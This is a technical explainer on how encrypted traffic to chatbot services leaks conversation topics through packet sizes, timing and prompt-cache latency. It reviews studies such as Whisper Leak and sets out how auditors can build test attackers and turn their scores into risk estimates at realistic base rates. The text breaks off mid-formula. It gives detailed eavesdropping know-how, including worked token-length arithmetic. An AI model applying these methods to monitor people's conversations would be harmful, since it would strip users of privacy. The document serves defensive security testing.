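# Repeated security testing of deployed language model services against side-channel attacks

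## What an observer can learn from encrypted language model traffic

A side channel is a way for a system to leak secrets through its observable behaviour, such as message sizes or response times, rather than through its content. Language model services, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, have several. They encrypt traffic between the user and the provider, so someone who records it cannot read the questions or answers but can see the size and timing of each message. Since 2024, researchers have used this information to work out what conversations were about and, in some cases, to recover part of the text. Inference from the size, timing, order and direction of packets is called traffic analysis. Where customers share a provider's stored intermediate results, one customer can also learn about another's prompts without recording any traffic, by measuring how fast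 the service responds.

Providers have responded with countermeasures, and security teams, auditors and customers have to decide how much to trust tests of them. That depends on what leaks and who can see it.

### From keyboard to screen

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a rash is contagious. The browser sends the whole prompt to the provider's server, usually as a single encrypted message (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, *What Was Your Prompt?*, 2024). An eavesdropper learns the prompt's approximate length from that message but nothing about its individual words.

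A language model produces text in tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and it computes each token from the prompt and all the tokens before it. English tokens are usually one to seven characters long and average about four and a half, as the Microsoft researcher Geoff McDonald explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025). A long answer can take many seconds to produce, so most chat services stream it, sending each piece while the model computes the next. The answer therefore crosses the network as a series of small messages, each containing one or a few tokens.

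Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, encrypts every message. When a connection opens, the server proves its identity to the browser and the two agree on secret keys, a process called a handshake. The sender then cuts its data into records and encrypts each one separately. The Wi-Fi router, the internet provider and every network along the way forward these records in units called packets. A message containing one token usually fits into one packet. Longer messages split predictably. ChatGPT's web application, for instance, split them at 1,200 bytes, so Weiss and colleagues could add the pieces back together.

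### Why encryption leaves length visible

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation between a message and its encrypted form as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the original data, the ciphertext is what travels on the wire and C is a small constant. The constant comes from the format of a TLS record. In RFC 9846, the current standard for TLS 1.3, Rescorla (2026) specifies an unencrypted header, which includes the record's length, and an encrypted body. The body holds the content, one byte for the type of content, optional padding (meaningless bytes that disguise the true length) and whatever the encryption algorithm adds. The usual ciphers combine the text with a stream of pseudo-random bytes, one for one, so they do not round sizes up to a block. If the service neither pads nor compresses, one more English letter in a token makes the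 record one byte longer.

Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts language models, asked a model about Portugal and captured the reply. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* reports that the packet containing the four-character token "Port" was 95 bytes long and the next packet, containing "ug", was 93 bytes long. Subtracting one byte per character leaves 91 bytes of overhead in both packets.

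The same envelope can serve for a worked example. Weiss and colleagues split the sentence "I have an itchy rash" into five tokens. Tokenizers generally attach the space to the word that follows it, which gives these sizes:

| Token | Characters, with leading space | Packet size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 92 |
| have | 5 | 96 |
| an | 3 | 94 |
| itchy | 6 | 97 |
| rash | 5 | 96 |

An observer who knows how many bytes the service adds to each packet can subtract them from the packet sizes to get the token lengths, in this example 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5 bytes. Anyone can find this overhead by opening an account and comparing their own messages with their own packets. Some services resend the whole answer so far with every new token. The packets would then measure 92, 97, 100, 106 and 111 bytes. Subtracting the overhead from the first size, and each size from the next, gives the same lengths.

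The people who maintain TLS have long acknowledged this leak, which is not a flaw in the cryptography. Rescorla (2024), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a draft of the present standard, wrote that "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits". The finished standard lets a sender add padding to any record, but Rescorla leaves when and how much to pad outside its scope, and warns that robust defences will probably slow transmission and increase traffic. Software may also lack the option to pad. Mallawa (2026), in *[RFC net-next 1/3] net/tls_sw*, a patch proposed for the Linux kernel in March 2026, noted that the kernel's own TLS 1.3 code did not support record padding. Customers therefore cannot tell whether a service has this leak just from a provider's assurance that it uses the latest TLS.

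### What timing adds

A trace is the recorded sequence of packet sizes and times for one exchange. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a list of packets, each with a time, size and direction. The times leak information through the gaps between messages and the wait before the first message.

The gaps vary partly with network and server load, which reveals little to an attacker, but they also vary with the text. This is clearest where a provider uses speculative decoding, in which a faster process guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together, so that predictable text arrives sooner. Carlini and Nasr exploited such differences in a paper whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. On open-source systems, they identified the topic of a conversation,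 such as medical advice or coding help, with a precision above 90%, meaning that more than 90% of the conversations they flagged were on that topic. Their results against ChatGPT and Claude were more modest; they could tell specific messages apart or infer the user's language. The gaps also add up to a total response time, which grows with the number of tokens. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Zhang and colleagues that used this total to infer the target language of a translation.

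Pouryousef and colleagues have the newest measurements. They ran ten downloaded models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each. The gaps differed between categories of prompt sent to the same model, and packet rates and streaming patterns differed between models given the same prompt. A classifier that used both sizes and times identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the average success rate across models. It identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the classifier chose from a closed list and had trained on examples of every entry, and none of the traffic came from a commercial provider. The researchers caution that their plot of the gaps cannot separate the time a model spends on tokens from delays in serving and packaging them.

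The wait before the first message is the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the response. It includes the time the service takes to read the prompt, so longer prompts tend to take longer. The delay drops when the service can skip part of that work by using a prompt cache, which stores intermediate results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the delay as a random quantity because network latency and server load change it from one request to the next. A consistent difference over many requests is therefore much stronger evidence of caching than a single fast response.

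### The network observer and the fellow customer

Two attackers can use these signals, from quite different positions.

A passive network observer sits somewhere on the path between the user and the service. Microsoft gives as examples a state actor at the internet provider, someone on the local network and someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router. The observer sees the size, time and direction of each packet. In practice the observer usually also sees network addresses, which show which service the user has contacted, although Pouryousef and colleagues withheld the addresses in their tests. The observer cannot decrypt the traffic and does not alter it, so neither the user nor the provider can notice. The same person can also open an account, send thousands of known prompts and record the traffic, which is how an attacker learns to recognise the traffic pattern a topic produces.

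An attacker who is a fellow customer holds an ordinary account with the same provider, sends probing prompts and measures the time to first token. Encryption offers no protection because the attacker times only their own exchanges with the service. They cannot see another customer's packets or answers. A fast response indicates at most that somebody who shares the cache recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, and it doesn't reveal who. The danger therefore depends on how many people share the cache. Gu and colleagues distinguish caches for a single user, which leak nothing to others, caches for an organisation, where colleagues might learn of one another's prompts, and caches for all customers, which expose everyone.

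A countermeasure against one of these attackers generally does not protect against the other. Message sizes remain visible even if every customer has a separate cache, and padding the messages does not stop customers from sharing one. A report that a service has passed side-channel testing is therefore incomplete if it does not specify which attacker the test covered.

### The token-length attack and Cloudflare's response

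Weiss and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tried to recover the text of answers as a network observer would, from token lengths alone. Token lengths can fit many different texts. By their count, "She has a ___ and a ___" has 795,600 grammatical completions even when the observer knows that the missing nouns have four and five letters. The task is easier with chatbots because they open with stock phrases and reuse the same templates, and an attacker can collect as many examples as they like. The team trained on first answers from a public dataset of about 570,000 general enquiries.

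Their software first split the sequence of token lengths into segments that roughly matched sentences, cutting at tokens of length one. After the start of an answer, these tokens are nearly always punctuation, because even the word "a" includes a leading space, so its length is two. The team had fine-tuned a language model to translate lengths into English, and this model predicted the text of the first segment. A second model predicted each later segment, using the preceding prediction as context. For every segment, the software generated several candidates and kept the one with the highest model confidence.

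The researchers scored each guess by cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning that runs from −1 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack, one that revealed the topic. They chose that threshold after 100 people had judged a set of 50 reconstructed sentences. The threshold is lenient, since a sentence about foods that help with "mental focus and productivity" was reconstructed as one about "weight loss and inflammation" and still passed at 0.53. Scores above 0.9 counted as highly accurate reconstruction.

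In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the attack revealed the topic of 53% of opening segments and reconstructed 27% of them with high accuracy. The paper's abstract gives these as shares of "responses", but the figures for entire responses were 38% and about 9%. Opening segments are easier to reconstruct because they contain most of the stock phrasing, and they are often enough to reveal the topic.

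The results varied a good deal with the set-up. On topics outside the training data, success on opening segments fell from 53% to 28%. A model trained on general web text instead of chatbot answers reached only 5%. On traffic from OpenAI's GPT marketplace at night, the success rate was 53%, compared with 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. For Microsoft's Copilot, it was 41% when the service sent tokens one at a time and 30% when it grouped some of them.

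The researchers began contacting vendors at the start of February 2024. Most acknowledged the problem and patched their systems within a month, while four did not reply. The researchers proposed adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the whole answer at once. The last option hides the token lengths entirely, but users lose the streaming they like.

Cloudflare chose random padding and announced it in March 2024, when the researchers made their findings public. Its service began adding a field named "p", filled with a string of random length, to each streamed message. In the company's sample output, the token " a" has 29 characters of padding and " southern" has two, so the message with the shorter word is 20 bytes longer. Customers did not have to change their software. Cloudflare also added padding to AI Gateway, a product that relays traffic between users and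 other companies' models. This protects traffic between Cloudflare and the user, but protection between Cloudflare and the model's provider still depends on the provider.

Cloudflare's engineers tried the attack using a testing notebook from the researchers. They reproduced the notebook's examples, but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. They also pointed out that an attacker does not have the original text to check a guess against, so cannot easily tell a near-perfect reconstruction from a fluent but wrong one. They still judged the risk worth fixing, and wrote that with padding the attacker "essentially loses the required input signal".

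That description fits an attacker who needs exact token lengths, but padding of this kind does not change when messages leave the server or how many there are. McDonald and Bar Or later showed that message sizes and timings together can reveal a topic without reconstructing the text. Weiss and colleagues' success rate ranged from 5% to 53% depending on the training data, the service and how tokens were grouped. On this evidence, passing a test shows only that one countermeasure on one service resisted one attacker at the time of the test.

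## Running a baseline test: collecting traffic and training an attacker

A baseline test measures how much a service leaks as it runs today. The testers act as the network observer. They send prompts whose topics they know, record the encrypted traffic, and train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise a prompt's topic from the recorded traffic. This classifier is the reference attacker, and its score on prompts outside its training data is the test result. Microsoft's Whisper Leak study is a good one to copy because McDonald and Bar Or ran it on 28 models at commercial providers and published their code.

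### Choosing a secret and listing the routes

The testers first have to decide which secret the attacker will try to learn. It might be the topic of a prompt, the kind of task, the text of the answer or the identity of the model, and the same traffic can reveal some of these more easily than others. McDonald and Bar Or chose a single topic, the legality of money laundering. Their attacker classifies each trace as either target traffic, on that topic, or background traffic, on anything else. Money laundering stood in for the topics an oppressive government might look for, such as protests, banned material or journalism. A provider should pick topics whose exposure would hurt its own users.

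The next step is to list every route by which users reach the model, because each route packages the text differently. These usually include the provider's web and phone apps, its API (the direct interface that programmers use), cloud companies that resell the model, and other firms' apps built on it. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a range of such deployments and found large differences between routes to the same company's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own chatbots grouped and padded their messages into packets of several thousand bytes, while the same companies' APIs only grouped tokens, about two to a packet. An app built on one of those APIs could leak more than the API itself, because common web frameworks pass the text to the browser one token at a time, regardless of how the provider sent it.

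The researchers then trained one classifier to sort traces into ten medical topics and another to sort them into ten legal topics, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table shows the share of traces that the classifiers sorted correctly.

| Route | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o API | 73.0% | 80.7% |
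| Chatbot built on a GPT model with a common web framework | 92.0% | 89.2% |

A test of the GPT-4o API alone would have missed most of the risk to people who use the chatbot. The figures may slightly overstate the attacker's success, because Zhang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the trace information from the plaintext API output, which a real eavesdropper would not have. The ranking of the routes is still a good reason to test each one separately. If a provider cannot test an outside firm's app, it can at least report that route as untested.

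### Collecting labelled traces

For the target traffic in Whisper Leak, a language model wrote 100 phrasings of the money-laundering question, ranging from "Is it bad to launder money?" to "What are the legal precedents related to money laundering cases?" McDonald and Bar Or sent each phrasing 100 times, for a total of 10,000 target traces per model. For background traffic, they drew 11,716 unrelated questions from a public dataset of Quora questions and sent each one once. They requested streamed answers and set the temperature, which controls how much the model varies its wording, to a high 1.0.

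Cloud-hosted machines sent the questions and recorded the traffic with tcpdump, a standard capture tool. The researchers kept the sizes of the encrypted TLS records in each response and the time between them. McDonald and Bar Or said on Microsoft's podcast that collecting data for one model took about a week on one machine, and that collection at this scale was one of their biggest difficulties. Repeating the test for several routes would require more time or more machines.

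The researchers took care to keep caching from distorting the test. The service received every target question 100 times and every background question once, so a provider that stored earlier work could have answered the target questions faster. The classifier would then have learned to tell cached responses from fresh ones, not to recognize questions about money laundering. To prevent this, the researchers inserted extra spaces at random places so that every query was unique. They did the same to the background questions, because otherwise the spaces would have marked the target class. A prompt cache works on the beginning of a prompt, so a tester who copies this method should make sure that some of the variation comes early.

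The other precaution was to shuffle the target and background questions together before sending them. If a team collects all its target traces on Monday and all its background traces on Tuesday, the classifier can learn to tell them apart by differences in server conditions between the two days. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), a study of how to validate traffic classifiers, lists collection order, network configuration, operating system state and other traffic on the machine as possible sources of such accidental clues.

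Some queries will fail. Content filters at certain providers blocked a few of the Quora questions, which left slightly fewer background traces for those models. Refusals are usually short and may have a recognisable trace, so the testers should log how many occur in each class. If the service refuses most questions on the target topic, the attacker may be detecting refusals rather than the topic itself, which is still a real leak but one the provider would fix differently.

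### Splitting the data and training several attackers

In each trial, McDonald and Bar Or set aside 20 of the 100 phrasings, with all their repetitions, and trained on the other 80 to test whether the attacker could recognise the topic in phrasings absent from its training data. They ran five trials, drawing a new set of 20 each time, and reported the median score.

They also reserved 5% of the training pool as validation data, which is used to decide when to stop training. They did not keep repetitions of the same phrasing together in this split, so the validation scores were probably too optimistic, but this did not contaminate the test phrasings. A bigger problem is that the paper describes all the background traces as going to training and validation, and does not specify which ones the test set contained.

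The study measures the attacker's success by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The classifier gives each trace a probability of being on the target topic, and the attacker flags every trace above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises recall, the share of target conversations that the attacker catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the target topic. AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs. A perfect attacker scores 100%, and one who guesses at random scores the percentage of the test set that is target traffic.

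McDonald and Bar Or put the score for guessing at 50%, which would be right only if half the test traces were on the target topic. The correct figure is probably slightly lower, since their four lowest scores lie between 46.2% and 46.6%. If the test set held 2,000 target traces (20 phrasings, 100 times each) and a fifth of the background questions, guessing would score 46%. These class sizes are inferred, because the paper does not state them.

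The study used three kinds of classifier:

- LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It receives the whole trace as one long row of numbers.
- An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The version used here read each trace in both directions.
- The BERT-based attacker started from DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on English text. The researchers sorted packet sizes and gaps into 50 bins each and gave every bin its own token, so that the model could read a trace as if it were a sentence.

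Each classifier ran on sizes alone, times alone and both together, so every model was tested against nine attackers. This range was useful because the best attacker varied from one service to the next. Against Llama 4 Scout, hosted by the company Groq, the BERT-based attacker scored 97.6%, while the LSTM reached at most 70.0%. Against Amazon's Nova Pro, the LSTM reached 77.5%, while the BERT-based attacker reached at most 57.9% and did no better than guessing when it used sizes and times together. A team that tested with only one classifier could have greatly underestimated how vulnerable either service was.

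The attacker's score also depends on its inputs. Against Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100.0% with sizes alone and 64.3% with times alone. Against Claude 3 Haiku, it scored about 80% with either and 91.2% with both. If testers report results for sizes, times and both separately, the provider's engineers can see which signal they need to hide.

Picking the best of nine scores biases the result upwards, because some of the nine will do well by luck. This hardly matters when scores are near 100%, but it could matter for a service where the attacker scores a few points above guessing. It is cleaner to choose the attacker on validation data and then run it once on the test set.

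A small team can begin with classifiers that take little compute to train. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, a study of general encrypted traffic, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) found that decision trees given only the first twenty packet sizes trained in about three seconds and matched a neural network that took about a thousand seconds. Judging by the evidence from Groq and Amazon, though, a low score from such a classifier is not a reason to stop testing.

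### The Whisper Leak scores

Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%. (The paper's text puts these 17 above 98%, but its table has only 13 at 98.0% or higher.) The lowest scores, still well above guessing, were for Google's Gemini models, between 81.9% and 84.0%, Microsoft's Phi-3.5, at 76.9%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71.2% and 77.5%. McDonald and Bar Or collected these data before several providers added countermeasures between August and October 2025, so the scores illustrate the method but do not describe those services today.

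Four of the models were tested on two hosts, the company that developed them and Microsoft, which resells them through its cloud. The table gives the best attacker's AUPRC for each model on each host.

| Model | At its developer | At Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.1% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

All three OpenAI models leaked five to eight points less on Microsoft's service than on their developer's own, while DeepSeek-R1 leaked slightly more on Microsoft's. A customer of either a developer or a reseller therefore cannot rely on a test of the other's service.

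It is harder to judge how much of each gap is due to the host. McDonald and Bar Or later collected new traffic from GPT-4o mini at Microsoft, as the unprotected comparison for a test of padding. LightGBM, using both sizes and times, reached an AUPRC of 97.5% on it. With the same inputs, it had scored 91.3% on Microsoft's traffic in the main study and 98.6% on OpenAI's. The two Microsoft collections therefore differed by about six points, almost as much as the seven-point difference between the hosts. The proportion of target traces may have changed between the collections, which would change the AUPRC even if the leak stayed the same. A tester who wants to compare hosts should collect from each of them more than once, preferably in different weeks, to measure how much the score varies when the host stays the same.

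McDonald and Bar Or varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o at Microsoft and found no statistically significant effect on the attack, so the scores probably do not depend on their choice of 1.0. They also ran the attacker live while an answer was still arriving and report that it identified the topic partway through, so it had not merely learned how long answers about money laundering tend to be.

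### A benchmark that keeps repetitions together

The September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues covers only models the researchers hosted themselves, despite the words "Cloud LLM Services" in its title. It is useful to testers for how the researchers divided their 60,000 exchanges.

The 60 prompts fell into six categories of ten: summarisation, code generation, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning, technical explanation and adversarial requests. To test whether traffic reveals the category, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the ten models, so that differences between models could not help identify the category. They divided the prompts into five groups of 12, called folds. They trained on four folds, tested on the fifth, and rotated until every fold had been used for testing. All 100 repetitions of a prompt stayed in the same fold.

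Using only the model's responses, the classifiers picked the right category an average of 67.4% of the time across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 11 points, against 16.7% for guessing. A classifier that identified the model was right 95.7% of the time on prompts it had not seen before, against 10% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 76.7% and 97.7%, but the lower ones are better for comparison because they come from the detailed tables, which list the features and data split used for each number.

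### Repeated prompts on both sides of the split

If a team records each question 100 times and randomly splits the traces into training and test sets, nearly every question will appear in both. The classifier can then score well by recognising individual questions, which doesn't help an attacker whose victims write their own questions.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much this kind of mistake can matter, using ordinary app traffic rather than language model traffic. They reported macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. On a collection of recordings from a 5G network, one model scored 0.992 after a random split, but the same model and code scored 0.567 when all the traffic from each recording was kept on the same side of the split. Each recording contained a single app, so the classifier had been able to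 identify the recording instead of the kind of service. The researchers acknowledge that part of the drop has another cause. Some apps had only one or two recordings, so the stricter split sometimes tested the classifier on an app it had never seen.

In their second dataset, a month of traffic from a national research network, however, keeping whole days together barely changed the score, which was 0.780 compared with 0.781 for a random split. Testing on servers that were absent from training cut it to 0.588. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) makes the general point that a grouped split removes only the kind of sharing between training and test data that the grouping covers.

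To find the right grouping, Sharma and colleagues suggest training a small decision tree on only a single identifier before training the real attacker. This check takes seconds. On the 5G data, a tree given only the recording each trace came from scored 0.983 after a random split and exactly zero after the stricter one. For a language model service, the identifiers to try would include the prompt's number, the machine that collected the trace and the address of the server that answered. If any of these predicts the topic on the test set, the split is wrong.

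Even with a correct split, the test prompts may closely resemble the training prompts. *SkillWatermark* (2026), which proposes a different attack, argues that the success of attacks like Whisper Leak depends directly on whether the user's prompt was in the training data. This is too strong as a claim about exact wording, since both Whisper Leak and the 2026 benchmark tested on prompts that the classifier had not seen. But the 20 unseen phrasings in each Whisper Leak trial were paraphrases of much the same question, written by the same language model as the other 80. They also amount to only 20 independent examples, however many times the researchers repeated them. A tougher test would take its target questions from real users, or at least from several authors, and use more phrasings with fewer repetitions of each.

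### Prompt length and other shortcuts

Repeated prompts are one of the things that can cause shortcut learning, which *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes as reliance on signals that predict the label in one dataset but have no real connection to the task. A model that has learned a shortcut does well on data from the same collection and poorly on other data.

Classifiers can use the length of the prompt as a shortcut, which testers can easily miss. In the 2026 benchmark, the median encrypted request ranged from 77.5 bytes in one category to 1,388 in another, presumably because a request for a summary has to include the text. Classifiers given only the request identified the category 51.7% of the time. A team that trained on all the traffic could easily have attributed to the response a leak that came largely from the request.

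A test attacker can fairly use request length if people who ask for summaries send longer prompts in practice, since a real eavesdropper sees the request too. The test misleads when the difference in length comes from how the testers wrote their prompts. Pouryousef and colleagues treated request length as a shortcut because a user can change it without changing the task, and they used the response-only score as their main result. The practical remedy is to report separate scores for the request, the response and both together. In their data, the combined score was 65.1%, slightly below the response-only score, so the request added nothing that the classifier could use on new prompts.

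A classifier can also use style as a shortcut. Most of the Whisper Leak target questions ask whether something is against the law, while the Quora questions cover topics such as rainbows, coding courses and falling in love. A classifier could separate the two by recognising answers to legal questions, whatever the crime. McDonald and Bar Or informally tried some near misses, asking about money and about laundering machines, and the classifier did not flag them. They did not report trying questions such as whether bribery or tax evasion is illegal, which would be a harder check. A tester can include a few hundred such legal questions in the background traffic and see whether the false alarms cluster among them.

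### A single target topic

Testing one topic produces a score for that topic only. The Whisper Leak results do not show whether questions about abortion, asylum or a particular illness would be easier or harder to detect, and a provider that tests only money laundering learns little about them. Each additional topic needs its own traces and usually its own classifier, but the same background traffic can be used for all of them.

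Some evidence suggests that the problem extends to finer distinctions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used closely related topics, such as different types of clause within legal documents, and their classifier still identified about nine in ten on several routes. In the 2026 benchmark, some related topics were harder to separate. The classifiers mistook 16.2% of code-generation traces for mathematical reasoning and 15.1% of mathematical-reasoning traces for code generation, since both kinds of prompt tend to produce step-by-step answers. Testers can see such differences in a table of which topics the attacker confuses, but not in a single average.

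It also helps to include traffic that fits none of the labels, because a test without it cannot show how much worse the classifier performs when unfamiliar traffic is present. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise 50 agents, which are language model systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. The median F1 score for an agent was above 0.85 when the test contained only those 50. It fell slightly, but stayed above 0.80, when the test also contained agents absent from the training data.

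### Clean laboratory networks

Test machines in a data centre have fast, stable connections and run little else, while real users may be on trains or crowded home Wi-Fi with other tabs open. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that network noise and more varied traffic may weaken the attack. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the attacker can tell where each exchange begins and ends. This is easy when the testers know the start and end times, but harder on a busy connection.

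An attacker's score can depend heavily on the network where it was trained. Sharma and colleagues trained a model on one of their two datasets and tested it on the other, using three classes common to both. It scored 0.25 to 0.29, no better than a trivial guess. These low scores don't show that the service is safe, because adding five labelled examples per class from the new network raised the score in one direction to 0.676. An attacker on the victim's Wi-Fi can collect such examples in minutes by using the service themselves. A fair test therefore trains and tests the attacker on the same realistic network and reports the cross-network score alongside the result.

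Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that their classifier became more accurate when they included the other connections that open during a session, such as those that load files from third parties. Filtering a capture down to the main connection makes the data tidier, but it may therefore discard information an attacker would use.

### One-turn chats

Every trace in Whisper Leak and in the chat part of the 2026 benchmark records one question and one answer, but people usually continue the conversation. McDonald and Bar Or did not test longer conversations, but they expect them to leak more because the attacker gets several responses to learn from and can also combine conversations by the same user. That seems likely if a conversation stays on one subject. If the user moves from a recipe to a medical worry and back, the relevant part may be harder to find. A baseline test can check this for a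 given service by scoring the attacker after one turn and again after three or five, using scripted conversations that stay on one subject and others that change subject.

A provider that adds agents to a chat service should collect separate traces for them, because its chat baseline will probably reveal very little about their traffic. A web search, a spell of code execution and an image download each produce a distinctive burst of traffic, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues could tell five such behaviours apart with 94.1% accuracy. They had to write prompts that made each agent use its special tools, because an email-writing agent that receives a casual health question replies without using them. Changes in how agents work together also affect accuracy. Pouryousef and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of ten tasks a team of agents was working on. It was right 83.0% of the time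 when the agents in the test communicated in the same pattern as those in training, and 52.0% of the time when they did not.

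## Turning attack scores into a statement of risk

A baseline test produces a score, such as an AUPRC of 98%. But the people who have to act on it need to know what share of the conversations on a topic an attacker would find by recording all the traffic to the service, and how many other people the attacker would wrongly suspect. That depends on how rare the topic is, and a sensitive topic is usually far rarer in real traffic than in a test set.

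### Why accuracy and AUPRC mislead

Suppose that for every conversation about money laundering there are 10,000 about other things. A program that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy is useless here. AUPRC is better because correctly ignoring background traffic doesn't raise the score. But the score depends on the mix of traces in the test set, which in Whisper Leak was probably almost half target traffic. It also averages over every possible cut-off, while a surveillance operator has to pick one, usually a strict one that keeps false alarms manageable.

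McDonald and Bar Or projected what each attacker's precision would be if there were 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation. Services with similar AUPRC scores had very different projected precision. The best attacker scored 91.2% against Claude 3 Haiku and 90.1% against GPT-4o on Microsoft's service. At a cut-off that catches 5% of target conversations, the projected precision was 100% for Claude 3 Haiku and 1.1% for GPT-4o.

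### The base-rate formula

Precision depends on recall, r, and on two other numbers. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of background conversations that the attacker flags by mistake. B is the number of background conversations for each target one. For every target conversation in the traffic, the attacker makes r correct flags on average and fB wrong ones, so

precision = r / (r + fB)

An attacker with 20% recall who wrongly flags one background conversation in 1,000 has a precision of 0.2 / 0.201, or 99.5%, on a balanced test set, where B, the ratio of background to target conversations, is 1. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, precision falls to 0.2 / 10.2, or about 2%. For most of the attacker's flags to be correct at that ratio, the false-positive rate would need to be below one in 50,000.

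Researchers who study website fingerprinting, the use of traffic analysis to work out which pages people visit, have met the same problem. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, use a version of the formula for attackers who look for several targets at once:

precision = r / (r + w + fB)

Here w is the share of target visits that the attacker flags but assigns to the wrong target. A provider that tests several topics needs this term because the attacker can mistake one topic for another, such as a question about asylum for one about abortion. Unlike false alarms from background traffic, these errors are not multiplied by B.

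Shadbeh and colleagues used real traffic from Tor, an anonymity network, as background traffic. When they trained the attackers on page visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada, the best attacker had 92.2% recall, with a precision of 98.7% at 1 to 1 and 95.6% at 10 to 1. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.34%. At 1,000 to 1, the same cut-off would give a precision of only about 21%. An attacker could choose a stricter cut-off and accept lower recall, but the researchers also report that performance degrades rapidly at that ratio.

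Attackers can sometimes succeed even when their targets are rare. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) cites a test at a campus gateway in which a classifier of anonymous traffic kept its precision above 93% when other traffic outnumbered its targets 1,000 to 1.

The right value of B depends on the topic and on whom the operator is watching. For an agency monitoring a whole country's traffic, B might be 10,000 or higher. If the agency already suspects a particular activist, B might be 10, and the attacker with 2% precision at B = 10,000 would be right 95% of the time. Agencies also differ in how much precision they need. One that can check leads easily may accept 5%, which means 19 false alarms for every correct one. Testers should therefore report r, f, and the precision at several values of B.

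Even f depends on the background traffic as well as the attacker. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from another detection problem. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless activity and 3.9% against "hard negatives", the harmless cases that are hard for detectors to classify. For a chat service, the hard cases would be questions on neighbouring topics, which is another reason to include them in the background traffic.

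### What "100% precision" rests on

Whisper Leak is best known for projecting how well the attack would work if unrelated conversations outnumbered target conversations 10,000 to 1. For 17 of the 28 models, projected precision was 100% while the attacker caught up to 20% of target conversations. For eight of those models, it stayed at 100% even when the attacker caught half of them. In Microsoft's announcement, McDonald and Bar Or described this as "no false alarms".

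The researchers did not send 10,000 background questions for every target one. They measured r and f on their test set and projected the rest. The paper does not state how many background traces that test set contained, but the published precision figures offer a clue. In the column for 50% recall, 10.5% appears four times and 2.8% twice. In the column for 10% recall, 2.3% appears four times. Nothing in the whole table lies between 10.5% and 100%. This is what one would expect if the attacker made only a handful of errors on a fairly small set. The formula gives these values for a set of 2,343 traces:

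| False positives among 2,343 | Precision at 10% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 2.8% |

2,343 is a fifth of the 11,716 background questions, the same share that the researchers held out of the target phrasings. This match supports the figure but doesn't confirm it. A few published values, such as 3.2% at 50% recall, do not fit a whole number of errors at exactly that recall. Anyone relying on the figure should check how the published code divides the background traces.

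If the inference is right, "100% precision" means that the attacker flagged none of about 2,343 background traces. The difference between Claude 3 Haiku at 100% and GPT-4o at 1.1% would then be a single flagged background trace, since one false positive at 5% recall gives a precision of about 1.2%.

### How many background traces a claim needs

Seeing no errors in a sample does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing none in N independent traces is (1 − f) to the power N. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/N, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound and call the rule of three. For 2,343 traces the bound is 0.13%, or one error in 781. At 20% recall and 10,000 to 1, precision could then be as low as

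0.2 / (0.2 + 0.00128 × 10,000) = 1.5%

So a result shown in the table as 100% is also compatible with an attacker who is wrong 98 times in 100. Shadbeh and colleagues therefore replace the measured false positive rate with an upper bound, the Wilson score limit, whenever an attacker makes fewer than ten false positives. The usual 95% version of that limit, applied to zero errors in 2,343, gives a precision of 1.2%.

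Turning the calculation round shows how large a test has to be. To support a claim that precision is at least p, an attacker has to get through

N = 3Bp / (r(1 − p))

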